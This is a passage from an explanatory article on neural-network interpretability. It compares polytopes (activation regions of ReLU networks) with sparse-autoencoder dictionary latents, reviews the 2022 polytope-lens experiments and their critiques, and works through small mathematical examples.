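# Polytopes and sparse dictionary latents as units for interpreting neural networks

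## What are polytopes and dictionary latents, and what problem were they meant to solve?

Polytopes and dictionary latents are two kinds of parts that researchers divide a neural network into when explaining how it works. A polytope is a flat-sided region in the space of the network's internal states, within which the network computes the same simple formula. A dictionary latent is a unit with its own direction in that space. It belongs to a large learned collection, and a handful of these directions added together approximate any one internal state fairly well. A group of researchers proposed polytopes as the basic unit in 2022, but most of the field went on to use dictionary latents.

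A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and passes every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function. The unit that produces one entry is a neuron, and the whole list of outputs is the layer's activation. An activation with n entries is a point in an n-dimensional space, called the activation space. An automatic training process sets the weights, so nobody decides what each neuron will do, and the finished network comes with no description of what its parts do.

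Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained neural network does what it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The later steps depend on the first, because if the parts don't match the network's actual mechanisms, no description of them will be both short and accurate.

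### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons are the obvious units to start with when interpreting a neural network. Some have a plain job, such as detecting curves in an image, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A unit that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats, so the label "dog nose" would not account for its response to metal poles. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, to words like "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

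Two papers from 2026 make it less clear how much of a problem this is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form after a subject ("The parents … are") and found that about 200 were enough. When every other neuron in the same kind of layer was held at its average value, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct form. Explanations built from dictionary latents needed about as many units. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same model for small groups of neurons that recur across millions of prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the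 contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts.

So a short list of neurons can account for a behaviour, but this doesn't show that each neuron on the list has one meaning. On roughly nine in ten prompts, the search also found no group of neurons that explained even a single layer. There is still a case for looking beyond neurons, though it is weaker than it seemed in 2022.

### Superposition, and what a threshold does about it

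A neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles. The usual explanation starts with features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French, though Sharkey and colleagues point out that the word has no agreed formal definition. The explanation assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more than n features, some of their directions can't be at right angles. This arrangement is called superposition. Each neuron is one axis of the space, and many feature directions have a component along that axis, so the neuron responds to many unrelated features.

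Slanted directions cause interference, which means that when one feature is active, the network also gets a small false reading for its neighbours. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied how a network can represent features despite this interference. Its model compresses a list of feature values x into a smaller space, h = Wx, and then approximates the original list as x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. With five features, two dimensions and each feature active only 5% of the time, the model learned five directions that pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

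Suppose the features are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, each direction has length one, and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The reading along each direction is the cosine of its angle to feature 1's direction, which is 1 for feature 1 itself, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two directions on the far side. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero without changing feature 1's. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours to zero as well, but it also lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69. The trained model compensates by making its directions slightly longer.

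When features 1 and 3 are both on, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the bias reduces both to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is off, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and the bias removes only half of that. The output therefore omits two features that are present and includes one that is absent. For this reason, superposition works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. It also needs the nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues found that without a ReLU, the same model keeps only as many features as it has dimensions.

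Thresholds can do the same deeper in a network. Black and colleagues give the example of one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later "car" neuron can add their activations and have a threshold high enough that it activates only when both neurons do. It then responds to car wheels but not to any of the other features on its own.

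This account assumes that features occur more or less independently, but in real text they don't. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model to compress records of which of 10,000 words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Words that tend to appear together ended up with related directions, and the resulting interference was useful because "December" helped the model reconstruct "Christmas". The ReLU threshold was still needed to filter out harmful interference, but it had less to filter than the pentagon example suggests.

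### How a ReLU layer cuts up its input space

The same thresholds divide the space into regions. A ReLU layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b). Its i-th neuron computes w·x + b_i, where w is the i-th row of W and b_i is the i-th entry of b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs for which w·x + b_i is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line if x has two entries, a plane if it has three, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. The neuron is on for inputs on one side of the hyperplane and off for the rest.

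An input's activation pattern has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Black and colleagues call this pattern a spline code. All the inputs that share a pattern make up one polytope.

Every polytope is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Neuron i is on when the linear inequality w·x + b > 0 holds, and off when the opposite inequality holds. Each inequality defines a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary, and half-spaces are convex. A polytope is the overlap of one half-space per neuron, and an overlap of convex sets is convex. Some polytopes are unbounded, though many geometry books reserve the word for bounded shapes.

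Within a polytope, the layer is an affine map, meaning that it multiplies its input x by a fixed matrix and adds a constant vector. The activation pattern is fixed there, so ReLU just multiplies each neuron's value by 1 or 0. The layer therefore computes h = S(Wx + b), where S is a diagonal matrix with the activation pattern on its diagonal. If the next step multiplies h by a matrix V, the result is VSWx + VSb, which is also affine in x. S is different in each polytope, and the map usually is too.

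Two neurons are enough to see all this. Take an input with two entries, x1 and x2, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

The first neuron switches along the line x1 + x2 = 1 and the second along the line x1 = x2. The lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the plane into four wedges.

| Region | Pattern (h1, h2) | Formula for y |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | (1, 1) | 2x1 − 1 |
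| x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | (1, 0) | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | (0, 1) | x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

At the point (2, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so y = 3. Both neurons are on, and the formula for that wedge also gives 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The formula makes it easier to see than looking at the neurons one by one that x2 has no effect in this wedge, because the neurons' responses to it cancel. Moving from (2, 1) to (2, 0) therefore leaves y at 3. At (2, 3), the second neuron is off, so x2 affects the output again, and y = 4.

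### What later layers add

A neuron added on top, ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), switches between off and on where y = 1. Its boundary has a different formula in each wedge it crosses because y does. Where both h1 and h2 are on, the boundary is the vertical line x1 = 1. Where only h1 is on, it is x1 + x2 = 2, and where only h2 is on, it is x1 − x2 = 1. These pieces join at (1, 1) and (1, 0) to form a single line with two bends. The line splits three of the four wedges, making seven polytopes in total, and misses the fourth, where y is always 0. In *Deep ReLU Programming*, Hinz and van de Geer (2020) analyze a nearly identical network and also get seven regions and a line with two bends.

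Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove the general rule that a later neuron's boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. The boundary is flat between bends, so the polytopes of a deep network stay convex. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, had already reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Once the whole activation pattern is fixed, each neuron's input, at any depth, is an affine function of the network's original input, so each neuron still contributes only linear inequalities.

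Different patterns can give the same formula. Four of the seven polytopes above share the output 0 because the last neuron is off in all of them. Hanin and Rolnick therefore distinguish activation regions (one pattern) from linear regions (one formula), and warn that a linear region need not be convex. The two nearly always coincide in practice, and "polytope" here means an activation region.

With m neurons there are 2^m conceivable patterns, but most never occur. If a single layer's hyperplanes lie in general position in n dimensions, the number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, i) for i from 0 to n. In the plane, two neurons give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, and ten give 56, out of 1,024 conceivable patterns. In a trained network with two inputs and 22 hidden neurons, Chu and colleagues found 266 patterns out of about 4.2 million. These examples have only two input dimensions,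 though, and the count rises steeply as dimensions are added.

This is exact only for activation functions made of straight pieces. Llama 3 models, for example, use a smooth function called SiLU, which has no sharp switch between off and on, so the boundaries of their polytopes are blurred.

The word "polytope" also has a second, largely unrelated meaning in this literature. The pentagon in *Toy Models of Superposition* is a polytope, as are the triangles and tetrahedra that the model produced in other settings. The corners of these shapes are the tips of feature directions, and their shapes show how features share a space. The polytopes of a ReLU network are sets of inputs bounded by neurons' thresholds.

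### Dictionaries of directions

Sparse dictionary learning assumes superposition, in which each activation is a sum of a few feature directions drawn from a very large set. If this holds, one can try to recover the set from a large enough sample of activations. Older tools such as principal component analysis cannot do this, because they never return more directions than the space has dimensions.

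The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to explain. For an activation x it computes

z = g(Wx + b), x' = Dz + c.

The first equation is the encoder, which turns x into a much longer list z whose entries are mostly zero. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation x' from the nonzero entries. Each entry of z is a latent, with a row of W that determines when it is active and a column of D that gives its direction. The columns of D are the dictionary. People often call latents "features", but a separate word is useful because researchers still need to find out whether a latent matches a feature of the network. Dictionaries can be very large; in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on activations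 from GPT-4.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, ‖x − x'‖² + λS(z). The first is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S, weighted by λ, that grows as z becomes less sparse. The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can build the same activation in more than one way. For example, suppose a dictionary has unit directions along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The point (2, 1) from earlier is then twice the first direction plus the second, but it is also the first plus about 1.41 times the third. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients is lower for the second combination, at 2.41 against 3, while a penalty on the number of active latents is the same for both. Reconstruction error alone cannot show which combination the network uses, if it uses either.

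SAEs differ mostly in the function g. The early ones used ReLU and penalized the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm). *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that with ReLU, removing false positives also shrinks the values of latents whose features are present. Suppose the encoder's number for a latent, before g, is 3 when the feature is present and 0.4 when it is absent. ReLU keeps the 0.4, which is a false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes it but also reduces the 3 to 2.5. The L1 penalty adds to the shrinkage because it grows with the size of the latents' values as well as with the number of active latents.

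Their remedy is JumpReLU, which outputs zero up to a threshold θ and the unchanged input above it. With θ = 0.5, the false positive disappears and the 3 stays 3. The penalty can then be a count of active latents, the L0 norm. But θ is hard to train, because a small change in it usually has no effect for a given activation, so the derivative is usually zero and can't show which way to move θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use an approximate derivative that is nonzero only when a value is close to the threshold.

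Gao and colleagues instead used a TopK function, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. This lets researchers set the sparsity directly and drop the penalty. As *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains, whether a latent is active then depends on the values of the other latents as well as its own. The same value may be kept on one input and set to zero on another where enough other latents have larger values.

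*AbsTopK* (2025) proves that each of the three functions is the exact solution to a small optimization problem, which is to find numbers close to the input while keeping a penalty for lack of sparsity low. The three problems differ only in the penalty. An SAE's encoder therefore amounts to one step of classical sparse coding, which repeats such steps for every activation until the answer settles. Using a single step takes less compute but loses some accuracy. By 2025, the variants that *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) counted as state of the art were JumpReLU and BatchTopK, a form of TopK that sets the number of active latents across a batch of activations and becomes a JumpReLU SAE after training.

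### One polytope, several latents

An input lies in exactly one polytope but can have several active latents. The point (2, 1) is in the wedge with pattern (1, 1), which specifies the state of every neuron. The same point has two active latents in the small dictionary above, and an activation in a language model may have dozens. The same latent can appear with different latents in many activations, and a researcher can try to study it by itself. A polytope is defined by the states of all the neurons together, so if a single neuron switches, the input is in a different polytope.

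Polytopes and dictionary latents also differ in how they are obtained. The network's weights determine its polytopes exactly, with no further training or choice of settings, and each polytope comes with the map that the network applies there. A dictionary depends on the sample of activations, the dictionary's size and the sparsity penalty, and it only approximates the activation it describes. It describes what an activation contains, but not what the next layer will do with it. The distinction is not absolute, because an SAE's encoder also has thresholds. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that with ReLU or JumpReLU, each set of active latents defines a convex polytope.

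## What did the polytope lens claim, and what did its experiments find?

Researchers knew about the geometry of ReLU networks long before anyone proposed using it to explain the networks. Black and colleagues trace the idea to *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Nair and Hinton, 2010), which argued for using ReLU units in image recognition. Nair and Hinton viewed each region as a separate linear model. They also noted that when ReLU units have no biases, multiplying every pixel's brightness by the same positive number doesn't change which units are on. By 2014, Pascanu and colleagues had a more detailed theory of how many regions a network can have.

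Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, linked the regions to the classes of the inputs. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and recorded, for each of 10,000 test images, only which of the 1,000 units in its last hidden layer were on. Plotted in two dimensions, these activation patterns formed ten clusters, one for each digit. Patterns from the same layer of an untrained network showed no structure. The researchers then classified each test image by finding the images with the most similar patterns. This method made 158 errors, compared with 161 for the network's own output.

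The result was weaker on harder images. On small color photographs in 100 classes, and with a different type of unit, the same method misclassified 43.6% of images, compared with 34.5% for the network's output. Comparing full activation values instead of on-off patterns gave an error rate of 37.5%. The on-off states therefore carried much, but not all, of what the network had learned about the classes.

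The mathematical framework came from Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*. A spline approximates a complicated function by joining simple pieces. A max-affine spline does this by taking the largest of several affine functions at each point:

z(x) = max over r of (a_r·x + b_r).

The absolute value of a number x, for example, is the larger of x and −x, and a ReLU neuron outputs the larger of 0 and w·x + b. A layer is a stack of such splines. Its output is A[x]x + B[x], where the matrix A[x] and the vector B[x] depend only on which function is largest for each neuron at x. A single max-affine spline is always convex, meaning that it never curves downward, but a network feeds one layer into another and can produce functions that aren't convex. Balestriero and Baraniuk later extended the theory to smooth activation functions. In the extended version, the binary pattern becomes a list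 of probabilities, and the map at a point is a weighted average of the maps of the different regions.

### Features as groups of polytopes

Black and colleagues posted the polytope lens on the AI Alignment Forum on 23 September 2022, as research from the company Conjecture. They called polytopes the atoms of a network and groups of nearby polytopes its molecules. A network has too many polytopes to study one at a time. In InceptionV1, for example, the input to one late layer has 40,768 dimensions, and every neuron from there to the output adds a boundary. Black and colleagues therefore suggested that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine maps. A network can treat two inputs alike by sending them to neighboring polytopes.

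The polytope lens kept the view of features as directions but modified it. The network is affine inside a polytope, so a direction has the same effect throughout it, and activations in nearby polytopes usually point in similar directions.

Black and colleagues measured how near two polytopes are by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns, which is the number of entries in which the patterns differ. The patterns cover all the neurons from a chosen layer up to some later one, often the output. Because the patterns of two polytopes that share a boundary differ in only one neuron, Black and colleagues inferred that the polytopes' affine maps should be similar, and that the difference between maps should grow, on average, with the Hamming distance.

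This inference depends on the size of the neuron's weights. Within a polytope, a ReLU layer with weight matrix W, followed by a matrix V, multiplies its input by VSW, where S is a diagonal matrix with the activation pattern on its diagonal. Switching neuron i adds or removes the product of column i of V and row i of W. This product is a rank-one matrix, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single vector. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) states the same result for two patterns at a Hamming distance of one. But a rank-one change can be any size, and the size of this one is the length of the column times the length of the row.

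In the earlier two-neuron example, y = h1 + h2. When only h1 is on, y rises by 1 per unit of each input, x1 and x2. Switching on h2 changes these rates to 2 and 0, respectively. If the output were y = h1 + 100h2, switching on h2 would change them to 101 and −99. Black and colleagues therefore assume that no neuron has unusually large weights. Lee Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, acknowledged in a forum reply that without a limit on the weights, the difference between neighboring maps can be arbitrarily large.

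Hamming distance can also overstate a difference. In the three-neuron network from the previous section, the patterns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) differ in two places, but the output is 0 in both polytopes.

Hamming distance is also an imperfect measure of boundaries. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) describes it as the smallest number of linear regions that a path between two inputs must cross. A straight path may cross more. In the three-neuron network, the line from (0, 3) to (0, −3) crosses four boundaries, but the patterns at its ends, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), differ in only two places. The third neuron switches off and then on again, so its two crossings don't add to the Hamming distance. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates a more extreme case, in which two regions are closer to each other in Hamming distance than either is to a region lying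 between them.

### Do small regions have a single meaning?

The first prediction was that a direction with several meanings overlaps with several regions that each have one meaning. To find such regions, Black and colleagues applied HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT2-small, a small language model. In GPT2-small, each point consisted of the values of all 3,072 neurons in one MLP layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). An MLP layer is the part of a transformer layer that contains neurons.

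They judged most of the clusters to be monosemantic. Some clusters in InceptionV1 corresponded to particular kinds of animal. GPT2-small had clusters for strings of DNA and, in its later layers, for specific emotional states.

Clustering the activation patterns by Hamming distance also grouped related text. In an early layer of GPT2-small, one cluster contained "http" and "https", and a cluster in a later layer contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Other clusters contained decimal points, references to figures and tables, or spans of time. Black and colleagues found this mildly surprising, because a pattern records only whether each neuron is on. But each entry is also an inequality that the activation must satisfy, and thousands of inequalities confine it to a small region.

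Black and colleagues made these judgments by reading examples. They didn't report the percentage of clusters that were monosemantic or a numerical score for coherence. They labeled one cluster "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

They also tested directions. A strong version of the polytope lens implies that directions should do worse, because a direction can cross many boundaries and its meaning might change along the way. Using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates activations as sums of non-negative amounts of a few directions, they found 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT2-small. For each direction, they checked which clusters the most similar activations belonged to. The directions were largely monosemantic, as were directions in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer.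 The comparison gave no reason to prefer polytopes, although it left each direction's meaning at lower similarities unclear because they examined only the most similar activations.

A commenter on the forum post questioned what the clusters had shown, since it's unsurprising that a network gives similar inputs similar activations. The commenter proposed a more demanding test, which would reduce each activation to its value along a single polysemantic direction and cluster those values. If a neuron had values near 2 for dog noses and near 5 for metal poles, for example, that separation would be strong evidence for the polytope view. Sharkey had already confirmed that the team clustered whole vectors. The commenter asked whether they had also tried this test, but the thread contains no answer.

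This objection matters because the first prediction was unlikely to fail. It required only that monosemantic regions have a nonzero inner product with the polysemantic direction, and almost every region does in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The clusters of patterns are also weaker evidence than they look, because patterns can preserve similarity even if the boundaries have nothing to do with meaning. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. With 3,072 random hyperplanes, the patterns of two vectors 30 degrees apart would differ in about 512 places, and the patterns of closer vectors would differ in fewer. Srivastava and colleagues saw something like this in the first hidden layer of an untrained network, which showed some clustering. Their contrast between trained and untrained later layers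 is better evidence that training shapes the patterns. Black and colleagues didn't report a similar comparison for their clusters.

Later work on larger models supports the idea that small regions have coherent meanings. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions. Some were narrow, such as one for the word "in" in different contexts, while others covered broad themes such as movies or emotions. A language model labeled samples of the regions, and the researchers compared its labels with graduate students' labels. The model and the students both rarely chose "no pattern". But these regions aren't polytopes. Each is a Gaussian, a cloud of points with its own center and shape, which the method fits to the activations without using any neuron's threshold, so regions can evidently be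 meaningful without polytope boundaries.

### Do boundaries fall between meanings?

The second prediction was that polytope boundaries should fall between different meanings. Black and colleagues gave two reasons. First, if thresholds suppress interference between features in superposition, boundaries should lie between the features' directions. Second, classification needs nonlinearity when no flat boundary separates two classes. An affine map can't make them separable, but a ReLU folds the data along its hyperplane, and several folds together can separate the classes.

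Black and colleagues calculated boundary density by dividing the Hamming distance between two patterns by the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the activations. If two activations are 10 units apart and their patterns differ in 500 places, the boundary density is 50. A plain count of boundaries would be misleading because images of different classes also tend to produce activations that are farther apart.

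In the trained InceptionV1, this density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The untrained network showed no such difference. Black and colleagues acknowledged that the difference in the trained network was small, though it was very unlikely to be due to chance (t = −14.7). A small difference can produce a large t-value when there are many pairs to compare.

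The gap grew in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues had expected this, because two photographs of dogs may share few lines and curves, but both contain fur and a dog's face. They also moved step by step from one image's activation to another's. In an early layer, density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most, but the trend was weak.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* summarizes similar findings from research on training, namely that networks that generalize better have larger regions around their data points. Networks trained on random labels can only memorize them, and they develop many small regions around individual points.

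Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied a related question in transformers. The residual stream is the vector passed from layer to layer, with each layer adding to it. The researchers mixed two prompts' residual-stream activations after the first layer in gradually changing proportions and ran the rest of the model. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For two sentences that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", it changed at a nearly steady rate. They concluded that the activation space contains stable regions, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different ones. The jumps became sharper with training and in larger models, and randomly initialized models didn't have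 them.

These stable regions were much larger than polytopes. Moving between two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B usually crossed one stable-region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign. That count understates the number of polytope boundaries crossed, because it leaves out the other layers and any unit that switched twice. Most polytope boundaries between two prompts therefore have little visible effect on the output. However, Janiak and colleagues compared only the two ends of each path, so polytope boundaries might still be denser where the output jumps.

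It is also unclear how much the stable regions reflect meaning. Janiak and colleagues compared random prompts from books and found that the pairs with the smoothest changes ended in the same token, while the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different ones. So two passages on unrelated subjects could appear similar because both ended in "the".

### What happens when an activation is scaled?

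The third prediction came from an experiment on InceptionV1. Black and colleagues scaled a hidden activation, which changes its length but not its direction, and ran the remaining layers. This could change the predicted class. For example, when they scaled up the activation for a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah. Directions therefore seemed to keep their meaning only within a limited range of lengths. Black and colleagues predicted that dense polytope boundaries would mark the limits of this range, so the class should change where the scaled activation crosses many of them.

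The evidence only partly supported this. Boundary density peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin, the point where every entry is zero. A similar peak appeared in every direction the researchers tried, including directions made of random noise, so the boundaries seemed to form a dense shell around the origin. As they scaled the activation up, it crossed fewer boundaries, but the class still changed many times. Black and colleagues concluded that boundaries appear to mark only the inner limit of the range.

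The shell was absent in an untrained network, which suggests that training produces it. But the untrained network gave the same output for every input, possibly because of a normalization step in this version of InceptionV1, so it was a poor baseline. If the untrained network in the density experiment did the same, it was a weak baseline there too.

Scaling an activation can change the predicted class even where boundaries are sparse, because the class scores still vary within a polytope. When an activation v is multiplied by c, a neuron in the next layer switches where c(w·v) + b = 0, which happens for at most one value of c. Neurons in later layers can switch more than once, but only a limited number of times. Once c is large enough, the activation therefore stays in one unbounded polytope, where the score for each class is an affine function of c. Suppose the scores there are c + 5 for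 "cougar" and 2c + 2 for "cheetah". The prediction changes from cougar to cheetah at c = 3, although no neuron switches.

Black and colleagues gave a similar explanation. Scaling a large activation can move it a long way, even if the map applied to it hardly changes.

Biases make an activation's length matter here. Without them, every boundary in Nair and Hinton's example passes through the origin, so changing an activation's length can never move it into another polytope. Sharkey made the same point in the forum discussion, saying that polytopes are essentially directions if all boundaries pass through the origin.

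Many transformers remove most of the effect of length in a different way. Before each MLP layer, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by their standard deviation. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) both become approximately (−1.22, 0, 1.22). *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, a forum post written in response to the polytope lens, concludes that a given MLP layer applies the same affine map to all vectors with the same direction, so lengthening a vector can't move it into a different polytope in that layer.

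"Monosemantic" in that title means only that the affine map stays the same, not that people can assign the direction a single meaning. The result applies to the direction of the whole activation. Strengthening one of several features in an activation changes that direction and may move the activation across a boundary. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, another forum post, points out that normalization also bends lines and planes. A boundary that is flat after LayerNorm can therefore be curved in the space before it.

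In the comments on the first post, its author proposed testing transformers by gradually rotating an activation toward a chosen direction and measuring how smoothly the MLP layer's output changes. A smooth change would suggest that researchers can ignore polytopes. The experiment by Janiak and colleagues was close to this test. Normalization keeps residual-stream activations near the surface of a sphere, so mixing two of them, as the experiment did, is much like rotating one toward the other. But the experiment measured the whole model's output, so it doesn't show how smoothly a single MLP layer responds.

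## Can a description in polytopes be broken into reusable parts?

Small regions of activation space may be poor units of explanation even if they have coherent meanings. An explanation is useful partly because its parts recur. Someone who knows how a network handles ducks and how it handles sunlight can predict what it will do with a duck in sunlight without studying that combination. Elhage and colleagues, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, call this property decomposability. It lets people reason about a network without keeping all of it in mind at once.

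A description in polytopes does not seem to break into reusable parts. An input lies in exactly one polytope, so two polytopes never combine to describe it. The polytope for a photograph of a duck in sunlight has to account for both the duck and the sunlight. If each combination of features puts the input in a different polytope, a catalogue of polytopes needs a separate entry for each combination.

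Suppose inputs can have any combination of 20 independent yes/no features. A dictionary needs 20 directions, and the description of an input is a list of the ones present. If each combination has its own region, a catalogue of regions needs 2^20 entries, about a million. A twenty-first feature would add one direction to the dictionary but double the size of the catalogue. The number of regions can be lower, because combinations that switch on the same neurons share a region, or higher, because a feature that varies in strength can spread one combination over several regions.

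Sparsity reduces the number of possible combinations, but not enough. If at most three of the 20 features are present at once, only 1,351 combinations remain. However, a language model has far more than 20 features, and even with 1,000, there are about 166 million ways to choose three.

A commenter on the forum post about the polytope lens raised the same problem, using photographs as an example. If features are directions, one can add the "sunny day" direction to the activation for a photo of a duck. The commenter asked how polytopes would help anyone extract what sunny photos have in common and combine it with the duck. They suggested that sunny photos might all have some subset of neurons in the same state, and that switching those neurons to that state for the duck photo could make it sunnier.

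### Clustering as a dictionary with one active entry

Sharkey conceded in reply that the team's method could not break a description into reusable parts. The team had chosen clustering to capture the "one thing" that a small region means, but that thing could itself be a combination of features. For example, a cluster of photos of ducks in sunlight would count as monosemantic, but clustering cannot split it into separate features for ducks and sunlight.

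Black and colleagues describe this limitation as equivalent to learning a dictionary with one entry per cluster, where the number of entries active at a time, k, is always 1. They write that this clearly isn't the best way to get a decomposable description, and that they would prefer a larger k.

Black and colleagues also gave a reason to tolerate listing every combination of features separately. Each combination produces its own pattern of interference, which can push different neurons over their thresholds. If every combination interacts with the nonlinearities in its own way, each behaves like a separate feature, and an accurate description has to list them all. But Black and colleagues thought the interactions almost certainly had some structure, and proposed looking for it by learning a dictionary of the codes instead of clustering them.

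By 2024 Sharkey had moved to sparse autoencoders, and wrote that using polytopes as the fundamental object gives "much too long mathematical descriptions", meaning that they contain too many objects. In a footnote, Sharkey attributed this problem to the clustering, which can't factor a network's function into parts, and said that a more compositional way of grouping polytopes might exist.

### What a region's map is made of

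The map that a network applies inside a polytope does have parts. In a network with one hidden layer, which computes y = W_out ReLU(W_in x + b), the polytope with activation pattern s has the matrix

M = W_out diag(s) W_in,

where diag(s) is the matrix S from earlier, with the entries of s on its diagonal. Let v_iᵀ be row i of W_in, which holds neuron i's input weights, and let u_i be column i of W_out, which holds its output weights. Because diag(s) is zero off the diagonal, column i of W_out only ever meets row i of W_in. Multiplying out the product gives one term per neuron:

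M = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + s_m u_m v_mᵀ.

Each u_i v_iᵀ is a rank-one matrix, and the pattern determines which ones to add. The constant part of the map is likewise a sum of the terms s_i b_i u_i.

In the two-neuron example from earlier, y = h1 + h2, two terms, one from each neuron, produce the maps of all four wedges. Both output weights are 1, and the rows of input weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1). When both neurons are on, the rows add up to (2, 0) and the constant is −1, so the formula for that wedge is 2x1 − 1. When only one neuron is on, only its term remains.

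The saving is much greater in a large layer. A layer in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons. If these were ReLU neurons in general position, the counting formula for a single layer would give more than 10^748 regions, each with a matrix of 589,824 entries. Each of these matrices is a sum of terms drawn from the same 3,072 rank-one matrices, and each neuron's inequality determines whether its term is included. In the forum discussion, someone asked whether a system could keep the regions but assign them unrelated maps. Sharkey replied that it would have to store and look up a separate matrix for every region, which is impractical when there are many.

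In a network with a single hidden layer, the fact that an input is in only one polytope doesn't mean that each polytope needs a separate entry. But the reusable parts are neurons, which are often polysemantic. For example, if a neuron responds to both dog noses and metal poles, its rank-one term appears in the maps for both.

How much this matters depends on how well neurons work as reusable parts, and some recent evidence favors them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many latents in transcoders, which are sparse dictionary models that predict a layer's output from its input, closely track a single neuron. For these latents, the neuron's activation alone predicted when the latent was active with a median score of at least 0.977, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

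Weakly active latents match their neurons less closely. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron matched to the most active latent typically ranked about 12th among the layer's neurons, while the neuron matched to the 32nd most active latent typically ranked about 250th. Some neurons are evidently about as good as learned latents, though a close match doesn't show that either has a single meaning.

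### With two layers, the parts become paths

A second hidden layer makes the parts depend on one another. Let s and t be the activation patterns of the first and second hidden layers, and let W1, W2 and W3 be the weight matrices in order. The matrix for a polytope is now

M = W3 diag(t) W2 diag(s) W1 = the sum over all i and j of t_j a_ji s_i u_j v_iᵀ.

Here v_iᵀ is row i of W1, u_j is column j of W3, and a_ji is the weight from neuron i in the first hidden layer to neuron j in the second. Each term corresponds to a path through one neuron in each hidden layer and contributes only if both neurons are on.

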